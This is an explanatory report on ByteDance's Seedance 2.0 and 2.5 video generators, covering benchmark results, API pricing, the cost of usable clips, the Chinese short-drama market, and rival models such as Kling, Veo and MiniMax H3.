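*CAST-Bench* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each requested sound comes from the right person or object at the right time. The researchers wrote 900 prompts, 100 for each of nine kinds of sound source, including speech, animals and instruments. About half the prompts ask for a single shot, and the rest ask for two to nine shots. The researchers generated three clips per prompt and combined up to 18 measurements into a score out of 100.

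| Model | Single shot | Several shots |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 78.1 | 73.2 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | 77.4 | 66.4 |
| Veo 3.1 | 74.5 | 56.9 |
| Kling 3.0 | 68.7 | 57.9 |

Seedance 2.0 has a modest lead over Veo in single shots and a large one in clips with cuts. The comparison with Kling is less reliable because the researchers gave Kling Chinese prompts to stay within its prompt length limit, while the other models received the English originals.

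These results support ByteDance's claim of strong synchronization, except that in single shots Veo's lip movements were closer in time to the speech than Seedance's. Seedance's mouth shapes matched the words better, and across several shots Seedance had the smallest timing error of the nine models tested.

Seedance 2.0 matched the requested dialogue less accurately in clips with cuts. It scored 0.884 out of 1 on single-shot clips and 0.589 on clips with several shots. Its successor scored 0.715 on clips with several shots, a much larger gain than in the overall scores.

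Liu and colleagues describe several failures that recur across the models. When two people should talk at once, one often waits for the other, or both mouths form the same words. A long line may end too early, and a short one may come with unrequested speech. Background sounds such as rain often fade or vanish while someone speaks.

The scores come from software, including AI judges, so their accuracy depends on how well these tools match human perception. The researchers checked this with three human raters per video. The rank correlation between the human and automatic scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.833 for single-shot videos and 0.784 for multi-shot ones.

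### Measured physics and detection

Most raters judge the physics in a video by eye, but *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it with programs. These estimate an object's position, size and speed from the video and check whether its momentum and energy change as physical laws allow. The paper tested Seedance 2.5 rather than 2.0. It used 600 scenes, each as a text prompt alone and as a prompt with a starting image.

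When generating video from text, Seedance 2.5 scored 92.2 out of 100 for following the prompt and its conditions but only 30.0 for mechanics, though both were the highest scores among the six models. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds that turn physical errors into marks by hand, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the clips were correct. Still, such a low score for a model newer than Seedance 2.0 is further evidence against ByteDance's launch claim about physical laws.

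A clip can break those laws and still fool a viewer. ByteDance hasn't published how often its evaluators mistook Seedance clips for real footage. Software may be better than people at telling them apart. *Mind the Rift* (2026) presents a detector that looks for a mismatch between a video's large-scale and small-scale patterns. The researchers trained it on clips from seven other generators and tested it on 27 from Seedance 2.0. It identified all 27 as AI-generated, and its lowest confidence was 73.4%, for a slow underwater scene. With so few clips, a detector that misses about one Seedance video in ten could plausibly have produced the same result.

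## What the clips cost and who pays for them

Individuals usually get access to Seedance 2.0 through a subscription to one of ByteDance's apps, while companies pay for each clip. CapCut offers the model only to paying users. For Dreamina, the foreign version of Jimeng, Atlas Cloud lists monthly plans at $18, $48 and $84, and says the site opened internationally around 24 February 2026. The more expensive plans include more generation and higher priority in the queue. Free users get 225 credits a day, enough for one or two short, watermarked videos.

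Volcano Engine published its prices for companies in early March. A million tokens cost 46 yuan, or 28 yuan when the customer uploads a video to edit, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance announces API pricing for AI video model Seedance 2.0* (2026). A new 15-second clip takes 308,880 tokens and costs 14.2 yuan (about $2.06), or slightly less than one yuan per second. If the uploaded footage counts towards the bill, editing a 15-second clip takes twice as many tokens and costs 17.3 yuan, despite the lower rate.

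Resellers charge more. Higgsfield charged $0.30 per second at 720p and $0.24 for the Fast version, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, so a 15-second clip cost $4.50 or $3.60. Segmind charges about $7.37 per million tokens at 720p, or $2.39 for a clip of the same length. A 4K clip would cost about $12.30 there.

ByteDance has since added cheaper versions. Seedance 2.0 Mini appeared on 15 June at half the standard price (王, *字节Seedance 2.0Mini版定价腰斩 视频生成打响B端价格战*). Seedance 2.5 Flash followed on 12 November at 0.99 yuan per second, about 34% less than the full Seedance 2.5 (杨, 2026, *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 flash 视频模型*). Abroad, Flash costs $7 per million tokens and the full model costs $10.70 (葉, 2026, *字節跳動開放平價影片模型 API 生成成本大砍逾三成*).

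| 2026 | Model and seller | Price per second | 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Seedance 2.0, Volcano Engine | 0.95 yuan | 14.2 yuan |
| Spring | Seedance 2.0, Higgsfield | $0.30 | $4.50 |
| Spring | Seedance 2.0 Fast, Higgsfield | $0.24 | $3.60 |
| June | Seedance 2.0 Mini, Volcano Engine | 0.47 yuan | 7.1 yuan |
| September | Seedance 2.0, a Chinese reseller | 0.44 yuan | 6.6 yuan |
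| November | Seedance 2.5 Flash, Volcano Engine | 0.99 yuan | 14.9 yuan |
| November | Seedance 2.5, Volcano Engine | 1.50 yuan | 22.5 yuan |

### The cost of a good clip

Customers pay for bad clips as well as good ones. Suppose that every attempt costs $c$ and has the same chance $p$ of success, and that attempts are independent, so a failure says nothing about the next try. The average number of attempts is then $1/p$, and the average cost of a success is

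$$C = \frac{c}{p}$$

In ByteDance's text-to-video tests, 51.23% of Seedance's clips were satisfactory in how well the picture followed the prompt. At Higgsfield's price, one such clip costs

$$C = \frac{\$4.50}{0.5123} \approx \$8.78$$

after an average of 1.95 attempts. Kling 3.0's rate on the same measure was 21.47%, which means 4.66 attempts. Bad luck also costs more with Kling. Four attempts would all fail about 6% of the time with Seedance and 38% of the time with Kling.

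The $8.78 figure is probably too low for most work, because it covers only one measure. If success on the three picture measures were unrelated, only 21% of Seedance's clips would be satisfactory on all of them, and each of those would cost about $21. A clip that does well on one measure probably does well on the others too, so the cost of a clip with a satisfactory picture is likely to be between $8.78 and $21. Requiring good sound as well would raise the cost further.

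Attempts at the same prompt are not really independent either, since some prompts are much harder than others. Imagine that half of a studio's prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 12% of the time. The average success rate is still 51%, but the average number of attempts rises from two to 4.7, because the studio spends most of its money on the hard prompts. It can reduce that spending by rewriting a prompt that keeps failing or dropping the shot.

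Whether Kling's extra attempts make it more expensive depends on its price. In *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, a translated report from the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Cheng puts Seedance's price at nearly double that of Chinese video models of the same generation. Cheng also says that Kling offered discounts of 20–30% to win customers. A satisfactory clip costs the same on both models when Kling's price is about 42% of Seedance's. The table assumes that Kling's list price is half of Volcano Engine's 14.2 yuan and that the discounts apply to that price.

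| Average cost of a 15-second clip | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 at half the price | Kling 3.0 with a further 20–30% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt satisfactorily (4 or more) | 27.7 yuan | 33.1 yuan | 23.2–26.5 yuan |
| Follows the prompt usably (3 or more) | 16.7 yuan | 12.1 yuan | 8.4–9.6 yuan |

On these assumptions, Seedance's higher success rate roughly offsets its higher price when the customer is demanding. For someone who needs only a usable clip, Kling is cheaper even without a discount. The success rates all come from ByteDance's own tests, so the comparison may be biased toward Seedance.

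### Drawing cards

The Chinese expression for repeated generation, "drawing cards", comes from mobile games that sell random draws. A player pays for each draw without knowing which character will come up, and pays again if it is the wrong one.

Long films need far more draws than the calculation suggests, because even an attractive clip is useless if it doesn't match the shots around it. *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* (市象, 2026) reports that the makers of *Hell Grind*, an AI feature film, generated more than 16,000 clips and 10,000 images for its first 22 minutes and kept 253 shots, or about one shot for every 63 clips. If every clip had been 15 seconds long and made with Seedance 2.0 at Volcano Engine's price, the clips would have cost about 227,000 yuan ($33,000).

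Cao Yun, who works for an animation company in Hangzhou, described the same problem to 市象. After half a year of work on a feature film, the company had about 20 minutes of finished material. At first it hardly limited how much staff could generate. Later it set a fixed allowance for each person and gave worse performance ratings to people who exceeded it or made clips that didn't reach the final cut. It also lowered the film's resolution from 4K to 1080p.

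Cao said that testing a prompt at low resolution before paying for high resolution often failed with both Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, because the same prompt could give a noticeably different clip at 1080p or 4K. ByteDance now offers a Draft mode in version 2.5, which lets users pick a sample before generating the final version. Some of Cao's colleagues went back to 2.0 anyway. Version 2.5 follows instructions more literally, so vague prompts gave worse results, and the staff could not afford to waste clips while they learned to write better ones.

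High prices can also lead people to accept clips they don't like. One director quoted in 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* said that settling for a flawed clip had often seemed better than paying to generate another.

### Queues and ten-million-yuan contracts

During the Lunar New Year holiday in February, demand far exceeded ByteDance's computing capacity. Users waited up to ten hours for a 12- to 15-second video, according to Cheng. Jimeng then sold priority in the queue to people who subscribed and bought credits. A strategy employee at a large company estimated Jimeng's revenue at about 140 million yuan in March and 210 to 220 million in April, nearly all of it from Seedance 2.0.

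The model's size may have added to the shortage, because a larger network generally needs more computation for every clip. Cheng reports that Zeng Yan, who leads the Seedance model, wanted at least 200 billion parameters, that some colleagues believed about 100 billion would be safer, and that ByteDance's managers backed Zeng.

When Volcano Engine published its prices in March, only ByteDance and a first group of invited companies could use the model through their own software. A public beta for business customers had begun by 7 April, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026) reports that Volcano Engine and BytePlus opened the service fully on 14 April. ByteDance was also adding copyright protections during those weeks, so computing capacity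 may not explain the whole delay in opening access.

Even after the opening, customers who wanted the full version had to commit to at least 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) a year. That version let them generate many clips at the same time and use real people's likenesses under license. At the list price, 10 million yuan buys about 700,000 15-second clips. Some smaller companies pooled their orders to reach the minimum, while some larger ones paid 50 million yuan at once.

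Zhou Zhipeng, co-founder of the production company Small Design, hesitated to sign a contract that would tie the company to one model for a year, even if a better one appeared. Zhou signed anyway because competitors with earlier access could release better dramas first. Zhou expected to spend 20–30 million yuan a year.

### Short dramas and advertisements

The main customers make short dramas, series that people watch on their phones in episodes of a minute or two. By June, Seedance 2.0 had become the industry's dominant production tool in China, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (June 24)* (2026). In *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*, Cheng puts its reported reach in the industry at about 95%.

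Cost explains much of this. Wang Xiaoshu, founder of the distributor Jiashu Technology, estimated that an ordinary drama of about 100 minutes costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan to film and 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to make with AI. The estimate agrees with Volcano Engine's claim that producers save 70–90%, although Wang and Volcano Engine both benefit from the growth of AI dramas.

One studio founder told 钛媒体 that computing must not exceed a third of a drama's total cost, or too little remains for wages and profit. For a 100-minute drama with a budget of 60,000 yuan, that limits computing to 20,000 yuan. At Volcano Engine's March price, the studio could generate about three and a half seconds of video for every second used in the finished drama. That is enough if a usable shot usually takes two attempts, but not if it takes five.

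Subcontractors have even tighter budgets. A small company in Zhengzhou told 市象 that clients paid it about 500 yuan per finished minute but expected the quality that 1,000 yuan used to buy. It used Seedance 2.5 for a character's first close-up and other shots that would impress a client, and 2.0 or cheaper models for the rest.

ByteDance sells the tools used to make these dramas, then earns more from the dramas themselves. They appear on two ByteDance apps, the short-drama app Hongguo and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Hongguo gives lifelike AI dramas a higher revenue-sharing multiplier than ordinary filmed ones, which encourages studios to make more of them. Producers also buy advertising on Douyin to attract viewers.

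Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, gave the example of a commercial that once cost 100 yuan per second to film and now costs a few yuan per second. Advertisers can use the savings to make more versions or buy more airtime. Volcano Engine's other examples are training data for self-driving cars and stage effects for the Spring Festival Gala, China's New Year television show. *Seedance 2.0* adds game animation and visual effects for film, but gives no sales or cost figures. ByteDance has also built the model into Pippit, a tool for online shops and other small businesses to make marketing videos and pictures.

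### Revenue and falling prices

Several people at large technology companies told 36Kr that by June, Seedance 2.0 was bringing Volcano Engine more than 1 billion yuan ($147 million) a month. At that rate, it would bring in about $1.8 billion a year. Volcano Engine had raised its 2026 revenue target for AI model access to 15 billion yuan, ten times its 2025 revenue from that business. Tan said that more than half of the business's revenue this year came from Seedance.

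Estimates of the profit vary. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported a gross margin of 70%, and several people in the industry guessed 90%, but Tan said the real figure was lower than outsiders thought. At 0.95 yuan per second, margins of 70% to 90% would mean direct costs of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 yuan, leaving ByteDance plenty of room for discounts.

In the first half of the year, even customers with 10-million-yuan contracts rarely got a discount. By September, a reseller was offering Seedance 2.0 at up to 45% off and the newer Seedance 2.5 at 12% off. The reseller attributed the change largely to H3, a model that the Chinese company MiniMax released on 31 July and later made available for customers to run on their own computers. TMTPost (钛媒体) puts H3's cost at about 0.1 yuan per second. A person close to ByteDance estimated that H3 had taken about 20% of Seedance's customers, mostly smaller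 ones such as advertisers, and said that Seedance's revenue had begun to fall.

Demand from drama studios was weakening too. Cheaper production let every studio make more series, but viewing did not grow in proportion, and only about 2% of Chinese short dramas became hits. Some studios laid off staff, and others turned to foreign audiences, where payments for some series fell to a dollar or less per 10,000 views. At those rates, a few tenths of a yuan per second of video can determine whether a drama makes money.

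ByteDance's own foreign sales of Seedance grew nearly fivefold in six months and made up half of the model's revenue by early November, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). The report gives no total, so sales in China could have fallen over the same period. Tencent, which also develops AI models, was among Seedance's three largest customers in China, and the video site Bilibili was in the top ten.

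## Kling 3.0 and the other rival video models

Kuaishou, a Beijing company whose short-video app competes with Douyin, released Kling 3.0 in early February 2026, a few days before the first users could try Seedance 2.0. Kuaishou had entered the field early, giving testers the first version of Kling in June 2024, when OpenAI had shown its video model Sora but not yet released it.

Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 have similar specifications. Both make clips of up to 15 seconds with several shots and generate speech, sound effects and music together with the picture. Kling 3.0's characters can speak Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The two models differ more in how the user controls them.

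### Shots, subjects and fixed frames

A Kling 3.0 user can leave the cuts to the model or fill in a storyboard of up to six shots, giving each a description and a length in seconds. For a 12-second scene, the user might enter a woman at a window for four seconds, the letter in her hand for three and a man at the door for five. A Seedance user has to write all three shots and their lengths into one prompt. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026), a commentary on Chinese video models, lists storyboard controls and finer control of motion among Kuaishou's selling points for Kling 3.0.

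The separate fields may be why Kling's cuts came closer to the requested times in outside tests, but this is a guess, because Kuaishou hasn't explained how the model uses the lengths. A drawback of separate fields is that a user filling in six boxes can easily forget to repeat a detail. If only the first description mentions the woman's scar, the model has to infer that it belongs in the later shots too.

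Kling also lets users save a person or object as a "subject", using several pictures or a short video, and attach a voice to it. For a conversation among three saved people, the user then only has to specify in the prompt who speaks which line. Seedance 2.0 users instead upload separate files and have to explain in the prompt which recording goes with each portrait.

Loose files leave more room for mistakes but are more flexible, because an uploaded video can supply a dance, a camera movement or a visual effect as well as a character. This helps explain why Seedance 2.0 supports far more kinds of reference task than Kling 3 Omni.

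Kling also follows the user's first frame more closely than Seedance 2.0 does. It therefore suits people who have already decided what each picture should look like, while Seedance suits people who have an idea and a lot of material to work from.

### Two short-video companies

Kuaishou's app averaged 417 million daily users in the third quarter of 2026, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). ByteDance's apps together have well over a billion. Asia Society argues that platforms of this size help developers because they hold enormous amounts of video and record what people watch and edit, which a company can use to tune its models.

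Neither advantage is easy to verify. ByteDance has not listed the sources of its training videos, which may or may not include Douyin. Viewing figures are also a rough guide for a video model, because people stop watching a drama over a dull plot as readily as over a visual flaw such as a deformed hand. Developers get much more precise information when a user generates the same shot five times and keeps the last one. Any company with a popular video generator gets this information, even if it has no short-video app.

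ByteDance is far ahead of Kuaishou in editing apps. Kuaishou has KuaiYing, where it first offered Kling for testing, but it has no app with the international reach of ByteDance's CapCut.

Kling had a head start in paying customers. It earned more than $20 million in December 2025, or about $240 million annualized, and by March 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $500 million, according to 杨's *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*. Growth then seems to have stopped. Kling's revenue was just over 850 million yuan in the second quarter, and brokers expected about the same for the third, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*. That is roughly $125 million a quarter, or $500 million a year, which is no higher than the March rate.

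By June, Seedance 2.0 was reportedly earning over three times as much as Kling. ByteDance had opened the model to companies in April, and the timing suggests that Seedance took business from Kling. But Kling was also offering discounts, so its customers may have generated more video while paying less.

Kling's revenue comes from companies that build the model into their own software and from professional creators who subscribe, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Kuaishou planned 26 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026, up from about 11 billion in 2025, mostly on computing for Kling and its other large models. ByteDance's annual capital spending plan is about 200 billion yuan, according to DoNews, but it covers far more than video.

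Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* puts Kuaishou's third-quarter net loss at 960 million yuan. The spending contributed to the loss, as did weaker advertising and livestreaming. Kuaishou now intends to rent more of Kling's computing capacity instead of buying it.

Kling also raised about 19.8 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) from outside investors, at a valuation of about $18 billion, in a deal that closed on 30 October. Kuaishou kept about 68% of the business. The investors include Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. Alibaba also has its own video models, which compete with Kling's.

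### Other Chinese models and their weights

Some Chinese companies publish the weights of their video models, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, adapt it to a particular style and keep using it even if the developer closes its service. ByteDance and Kuaishou keep the weights of Seedance and Kling private.

| Model | Company | What it offers | Public weights |
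|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | Alibaba | General video generation, with version 3.0 the latest | Earlier versions |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | Video and 3D generation | Yes |
| H3 | MiniMax | Low cost, about 0.1 yuan per second | Yes |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | ShengShu | Up to 15 reference images and 3 recordings, 4K output | No |
| PixVerse | AISphere | A separate model, R1, generates 1080p video in real time | No |
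| MAGI-2 | Sand.ai | 30-second clips at 1080p, up to 20 reference files | Promised |

ShengShu released Vidu Q4 Preview on 8 October at prices from 0.09 yuan per second, according to 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*. That is less than a tenth of what Volcano Engine charged for Seedance 2.0 in March. Ignoring the user's time, a usable clip would cost less from Vidu than from Seedance even if Vidu produced usable clips only a tenth as often. But the lowest price probably applies to a low-quality setting.

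Sand.ai, a start-up, released MAGI-2 in November. A 30-second clip at 1080p costs 15 yuan, a tenth of the price of leading closed models, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). The saving looks smaller against Seedance 2.5. At Volcano Engine's price of 1.50 yuan per second, 30 seconds would cost 45 yuan, three times as much, though the two prices may be for different resolutions.

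If Sand.ai publishes MAGI-2's weights as planned, few individuals will be able to run the model at home. Its 480 billion parameters take up 960 gigabytes at two bytes each, enough to fill twelve data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and generating video requires more memory still. Most users will still have to rent the model, but several companies will be able to offer it and compete on price.

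SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark project, compared many of these models in October on generating video from a starting image. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | MiniMax | 71.46 |
| Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash | Google | 67.38 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 66.63 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | 65.79 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 64.63 |
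| Kling V3 Pro | Kuaishou | 64.06 |

Where 快科技 breaks down a Chinese total, the total is the average of the scores for basic abilities and practical uses. H3's lead comes entirely from practical uses, where it scored 75.82 to Wan 3.0's 64.75. Wan scored slightly higher in basic abilities.

Seedance placed fifth on a score that reflects refusals as well as picture quality. SuperCLUE gave a zero when a model refused a task, for example because the picture showed a real person, and Seedance 2.5 and Google's model both lost points this way. If Seedance refused about one task in ten, its average on the rest would equal H3's overall score. A refusal is as bad as a failed clip for someone who needs those tasks, but a studio that uses invented characters may never run into a refusal.

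### Google's models and the end of Sora

Google's Veo was the main Western competitor when Seedance 2.0 appeared. Google has since put most of its effort into Gemini Omni, which generates video from many kinds of input. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Omni*, places Omni in the company's main Gemini family and still lists Veo among the specialized models.

The latest version, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, came out on 5 November. According to Google's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026), it generates and edits clips of up to 15 seconds and costs 30% less than its predecessor. The previous limit was ten seconds. Users can edit a clip through conversation, requesting successive changes instead of rewriting the whole prompt each time. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that access through the Gemini app initially requires Google's most expensive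 subscription, while free users can try some of the features in Google's Flow and Vids.

OpenAI released Sora 2 in autumn 2025, along with an app for making and sharing short clips, but left the market when it closed Sora in the first half of 2026. *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* (王, 2026) attributes the closure to commercial difficulties.

The way people used Sora helps explain those difficulties. Someone who makes a joke clip for friends won't pay much for it, yet the clip takes as much computing as a shot that a drama studio can sell. OpenAI could also use the same chips for its chatbot and coding tools, which customers were already paying for. Quality is a less convincing explanation, because Sora 2 Pro did about as well as Veo in ByteDance's tests, and Google kept Veo.

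According to 杨, some of Sora's users moved to Chinese services after the closure, which gave Kling a temporary boost. The boost can't have been large or lasting, because Kling's second-quarter revenue was no higher than it would have been at March's rate.

### Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0

ByteDance doubled its maximum clip length to 30 seconds on 31 July, and Kuaishou did the same on 15 October. Their other changes mostly followed the separate priorities each company already had.

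Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips, more than three times as many of each as version 2.0. Users can also extend a clip several times to make a film of several minutes. Extension was the weakest reference task for version 2.0. In one example, ByteDance Seed prompted the model for 30 more seconds of a story on a subway train. A boy with a football dashes out when the doors open, and a man chases him across the platform and into the street.

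The new version can also edit picture or sound at specific times in a clip. Users can include times in their prompts too. One of ByteDance's example prompts, for a Peking opera scene, describes separate actions for seconds 0 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20, and uses four images for the three performers and the stage. This resembles Kling's storyboard, except that the user still writes everything into the prompt.

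Kuaishou gave users more ways to decide in advance what a clip shows. Kling 4.0 accepts up to ten keyframes, which are images that the clip has to reach at chosen moments. Ten keyframes spaced evenly from the start of a 30-second clip to its end are a little over three seconds apart. This gives an animator close control over poses, but two keyframes that don't fit together can force an unnatural movement between them.

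According to *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线* (杨, 2026), Kling 4.0 also accepts up to 15 references per clip, including at most ten images, five videos and seven subjects. Users can extend a clip to two minutes. The sound is now in stereo, which Seedance 2.0 already offered in February.

For professional editors, the most useful addition may be 10-bit HDR, which stores 1,024 levels of each colour instead of the usual 256. The extra levels let an editor brighten a night scene without creating visible bands in the sky. At the October launch, Kuaishou still described 4K output as a coming feature, according to 杨 (2026), in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出*.

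gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026) describes Kling 4.0 as competitive with Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 in benchmarks but not clearly better.

Creators still complain about all of these models. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison of Seedance, Kling, Vidu and Wan, lists faces that change between shots, noodles that turn strangely on the chopsticks and shop signs full of garbled Chinese characters. Making a few test clips cost about 100 yuan.

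### Does China lead in AI video?

Public rankings have shown all year that Chinese companies make many of the best video models. The top model has not always been Chinese, though, and in November, whether a Chinese model came first depended on the ranking.

| Date in 2026 | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video | Five of the top ten models are Chinese |
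| 15 February | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video | Six of the top nine models are Chinese |
| 6 March | Arena, text-to-video | Google is first |
| 8 April | Arena, text-to-video and image-to-video | Seedance 2.0 is first in both |
| 5 November | Arena, both video lists | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash is first |
| 9–15 November | Arena, video | Seedance 2.0 is sixth, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth |
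| 26 November | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video | MAGI-2 is first |

The February results reproduced in the Asia Society commentary hardly include Seedance 2.0, which was too new, so they show that China already had several strong models before ByteDance's release. The commentary calls Seedance 2.0 "clearly a leap ahead" of every other model, but its evidence was clips that influencers had chosen to post. The April votes later put Seedance 2.0 first by a modest margin.

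Wan 3.0 entered the top three when it first appeared on Arena in early September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings. Ten weeks later it was eighth. The headline of the November *AI大模型周榜* (2026) places Chinese models in the top five for video, but the highest position the edition reports for one is sixth. It also ranks Seedance 2.0 one place above its successor, though differences this small may mean nothing.

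Google's return to first place on Arena is the clearest evidence that Chinese models don't lead overall. DoNews reports that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash topped both lists on the day it came out, and that its clips are half as long as those of Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0. Google's previous version had already beaten every Chinese model except H3 on SuperCLUE, even though it scored zero on the tasks it refused.

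MAGI-2 gave China a first place again at the end of November, but on a different site and only for clips that start from an image. The two sites have different voters and prompts, so neither result invalidates the other.

Asia Society's commentary calls China's lead "structural" and gives data as the first reason. That explanation fits ByteDance and Kuaishou, which own large short-video platforms, but not MiniMax or Sand.ai, which reached the top of rankings without a platform of comparable size. It also doesn't distinguish China from the United States, because Google owns YouTube, as the commentary acknowledges. The commentary adds that Google and other American laboratories have more computing power. Weak copyright enforcement in China may give developers more training material, but the commentary points out that OpenAI also has a history of misusing copyrighted work.

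Electricity is a very small part of the price of a clip, although the argument also cites cheap energy because generating video takes so much computing. Seedance 1.0 needed 41.4 seconds on an Nvidia L20 to make five seconds of video. At the chip's maximum power of 275 watts, that is about 3 watt-hours, which costs about 0.03 cents at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. Even if Seedance 2.0 needed a hundred times as much, the electricity would cost about three cents, while five seconds of video cost about 69 cents at Volcano Engine's March price. Energy matters more if a shortage stops companies from building data centres, as the commentary describes in the United States.

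Demand for short dramas explains more. The number of short dramas active on Kuaishou each day rose by more than 350% between January and September, and entertainment content companies more than doubled their marketing spending from a year earlier. Companies that make short dramas need many minutes of video every week, know what each minute is worth to them and will switch models to save money. A developer in China can therefore earn back the cost of a better model quickly, as ByteDance did. OpenAI had no comparable group of customers for Sora.

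This demand favors low prices as well as quality, which may be why so many Chinese companies compete on cost. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that at least one model with public weights was in the top three of a November ranking based on Artificial Analysis' scores. Public weights make a national lead harder to keep, because an American studio can run H3 on American chips and a competitor can study how it works.

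The priorities of American laboratories matter too. Asia Society argues that they have concentrated money and prestige on language and coding, and the end of Sora is consistent with this. Google, the exception, kept developing video models alongside its language models, and by November it was ahead of ByteDance on Arena.

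## How the clips spread and what creators and critics said

Before any ranking included Seedance 2.0, people judged it by the clips its first users posted. Only a limited group could use the model then, so almost everyone else saw selected results. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models and so stood to benefit from the excitement, was one of the X accounts that praised the movement in the videos. PetaPixel also relayed a comment from Wang Lei, a programmer in Guangdong, who found it "very hard to tell whether a video is generated by AI."

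### From Jimeng to Weibo and X

Many of the clips reworked famous shows and people. RTÉ (2026) reproduced a 9 February X post with scenes modelled on the animated series *Arcane*. The poster wrote that the series had cost $250 million and that one person could now make such pictures for a tiny fraction of that. But the original budget paid for two seasons and for designing the characters and painted look that the clip copied.

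Other users made new endings for *Game of Thrones* and *Stranger Things*. The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) mentions a clip in which the feuding rappers Kendrick Lamar and Drake make peace on a talk show. In another, the vengeful girl from the horror film *The Ring* climbs out of a television to pet a cat.

A two-minute video on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, cast the rapper Ye (formerly Kanye West) and the reality television star Kim Kardashian in a palace drama set in imperial China, speaking and singing in Mandarin. Reuters (2026) reported that it had about a million views around the time of the official launch. Since Seedance 2.0 generates at most 15 seconds at a time, the video's creator must have joined at least eight clips and probably discarded others.

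Hashtags about the model had drawn tens of millions of clicks on Weibo by then. The total covers several hashtags and may include repeat clicks, so it shows that the topic was popular but not how many people saw or liked the clips.

Elon Musk replied "It's happening fast" to a post on X praising the model. Reuters reported that Seedance had "impressed" Musk, but his reply doesn't clearly support that. It is about the pace of progress, and "it" could mean AI video in general. Musk did not say that Seedance was better than other models or that he had tried it. He also had a business interest in the subject, because his company xAI makes a competing model, Grok Imagine Video.

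### The comparison with DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its language model R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek charged far less than OpenAI and published R1's weights.

DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million. The figure left out earlier research and experiments, but investors took it as a sign that good AI might need far fewer expensive chips. Nvidia, the main maker of those chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

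Some American commentators called this a "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. In an editorial on 11 February 2026, the state-backed newspaper Global Times recalled that debate and argued that Seedance 2.0 had gone further, creating "a wave of admiration for China within Silicon Valley." The state-owned Beijing Daily started the Weibo hashtag "from DeepSeek to Seedance, China's AI has succeeded."

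The editorial came out a day before the official launch, when few people in Silicon Valley could have used the model. Over the next week, the loudest American reaction came from Hollywood, which was mostly alarmed.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Language model for reasoning | Video and sound generator |
| Developer | A small start-up | A company with about 120,000 employees |
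| Weights | Public | Private |
| Training cost | About $5.6 million for the final run of the underlying model | Undisclosed |
| Price | Far below OpenAI's | Nearly double that of comparable Chinese models |
| First market effect | American chip shares fell | Chinese technology shares rose |

The comparison between Seedance 2.0 and R1 is strongest on surprise and quality. Both models came out shortly before the Spring Festival, and users abroad soon considered both as good as the best American models. On quality alone, Global Times's view was defensible, since R1 only matched its main American rival, while Seedance 2.0 led the public votes two months later.

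The comparison with DeepSeek's R1 fails on cost. Nobody outside ByteDance knows what Seedance cost to train, and customers paid a premium for it, although The Asia Business Daily wrote of a possible "second DeepSeek shock" from cheap, efficient Chinese models. Seedance's long queues also came from a shortage of chips, whereas R1 had made investors wonder whether the world needed so many.

The private weights also limited how Seedance could spread. Asia Society points out that most leading Chinese language models, including R1, have public weights, which helps foreign developers adopt them. ByteDance kept control of Seedance, so it could restrict features or hold back a foreign release when people objected.

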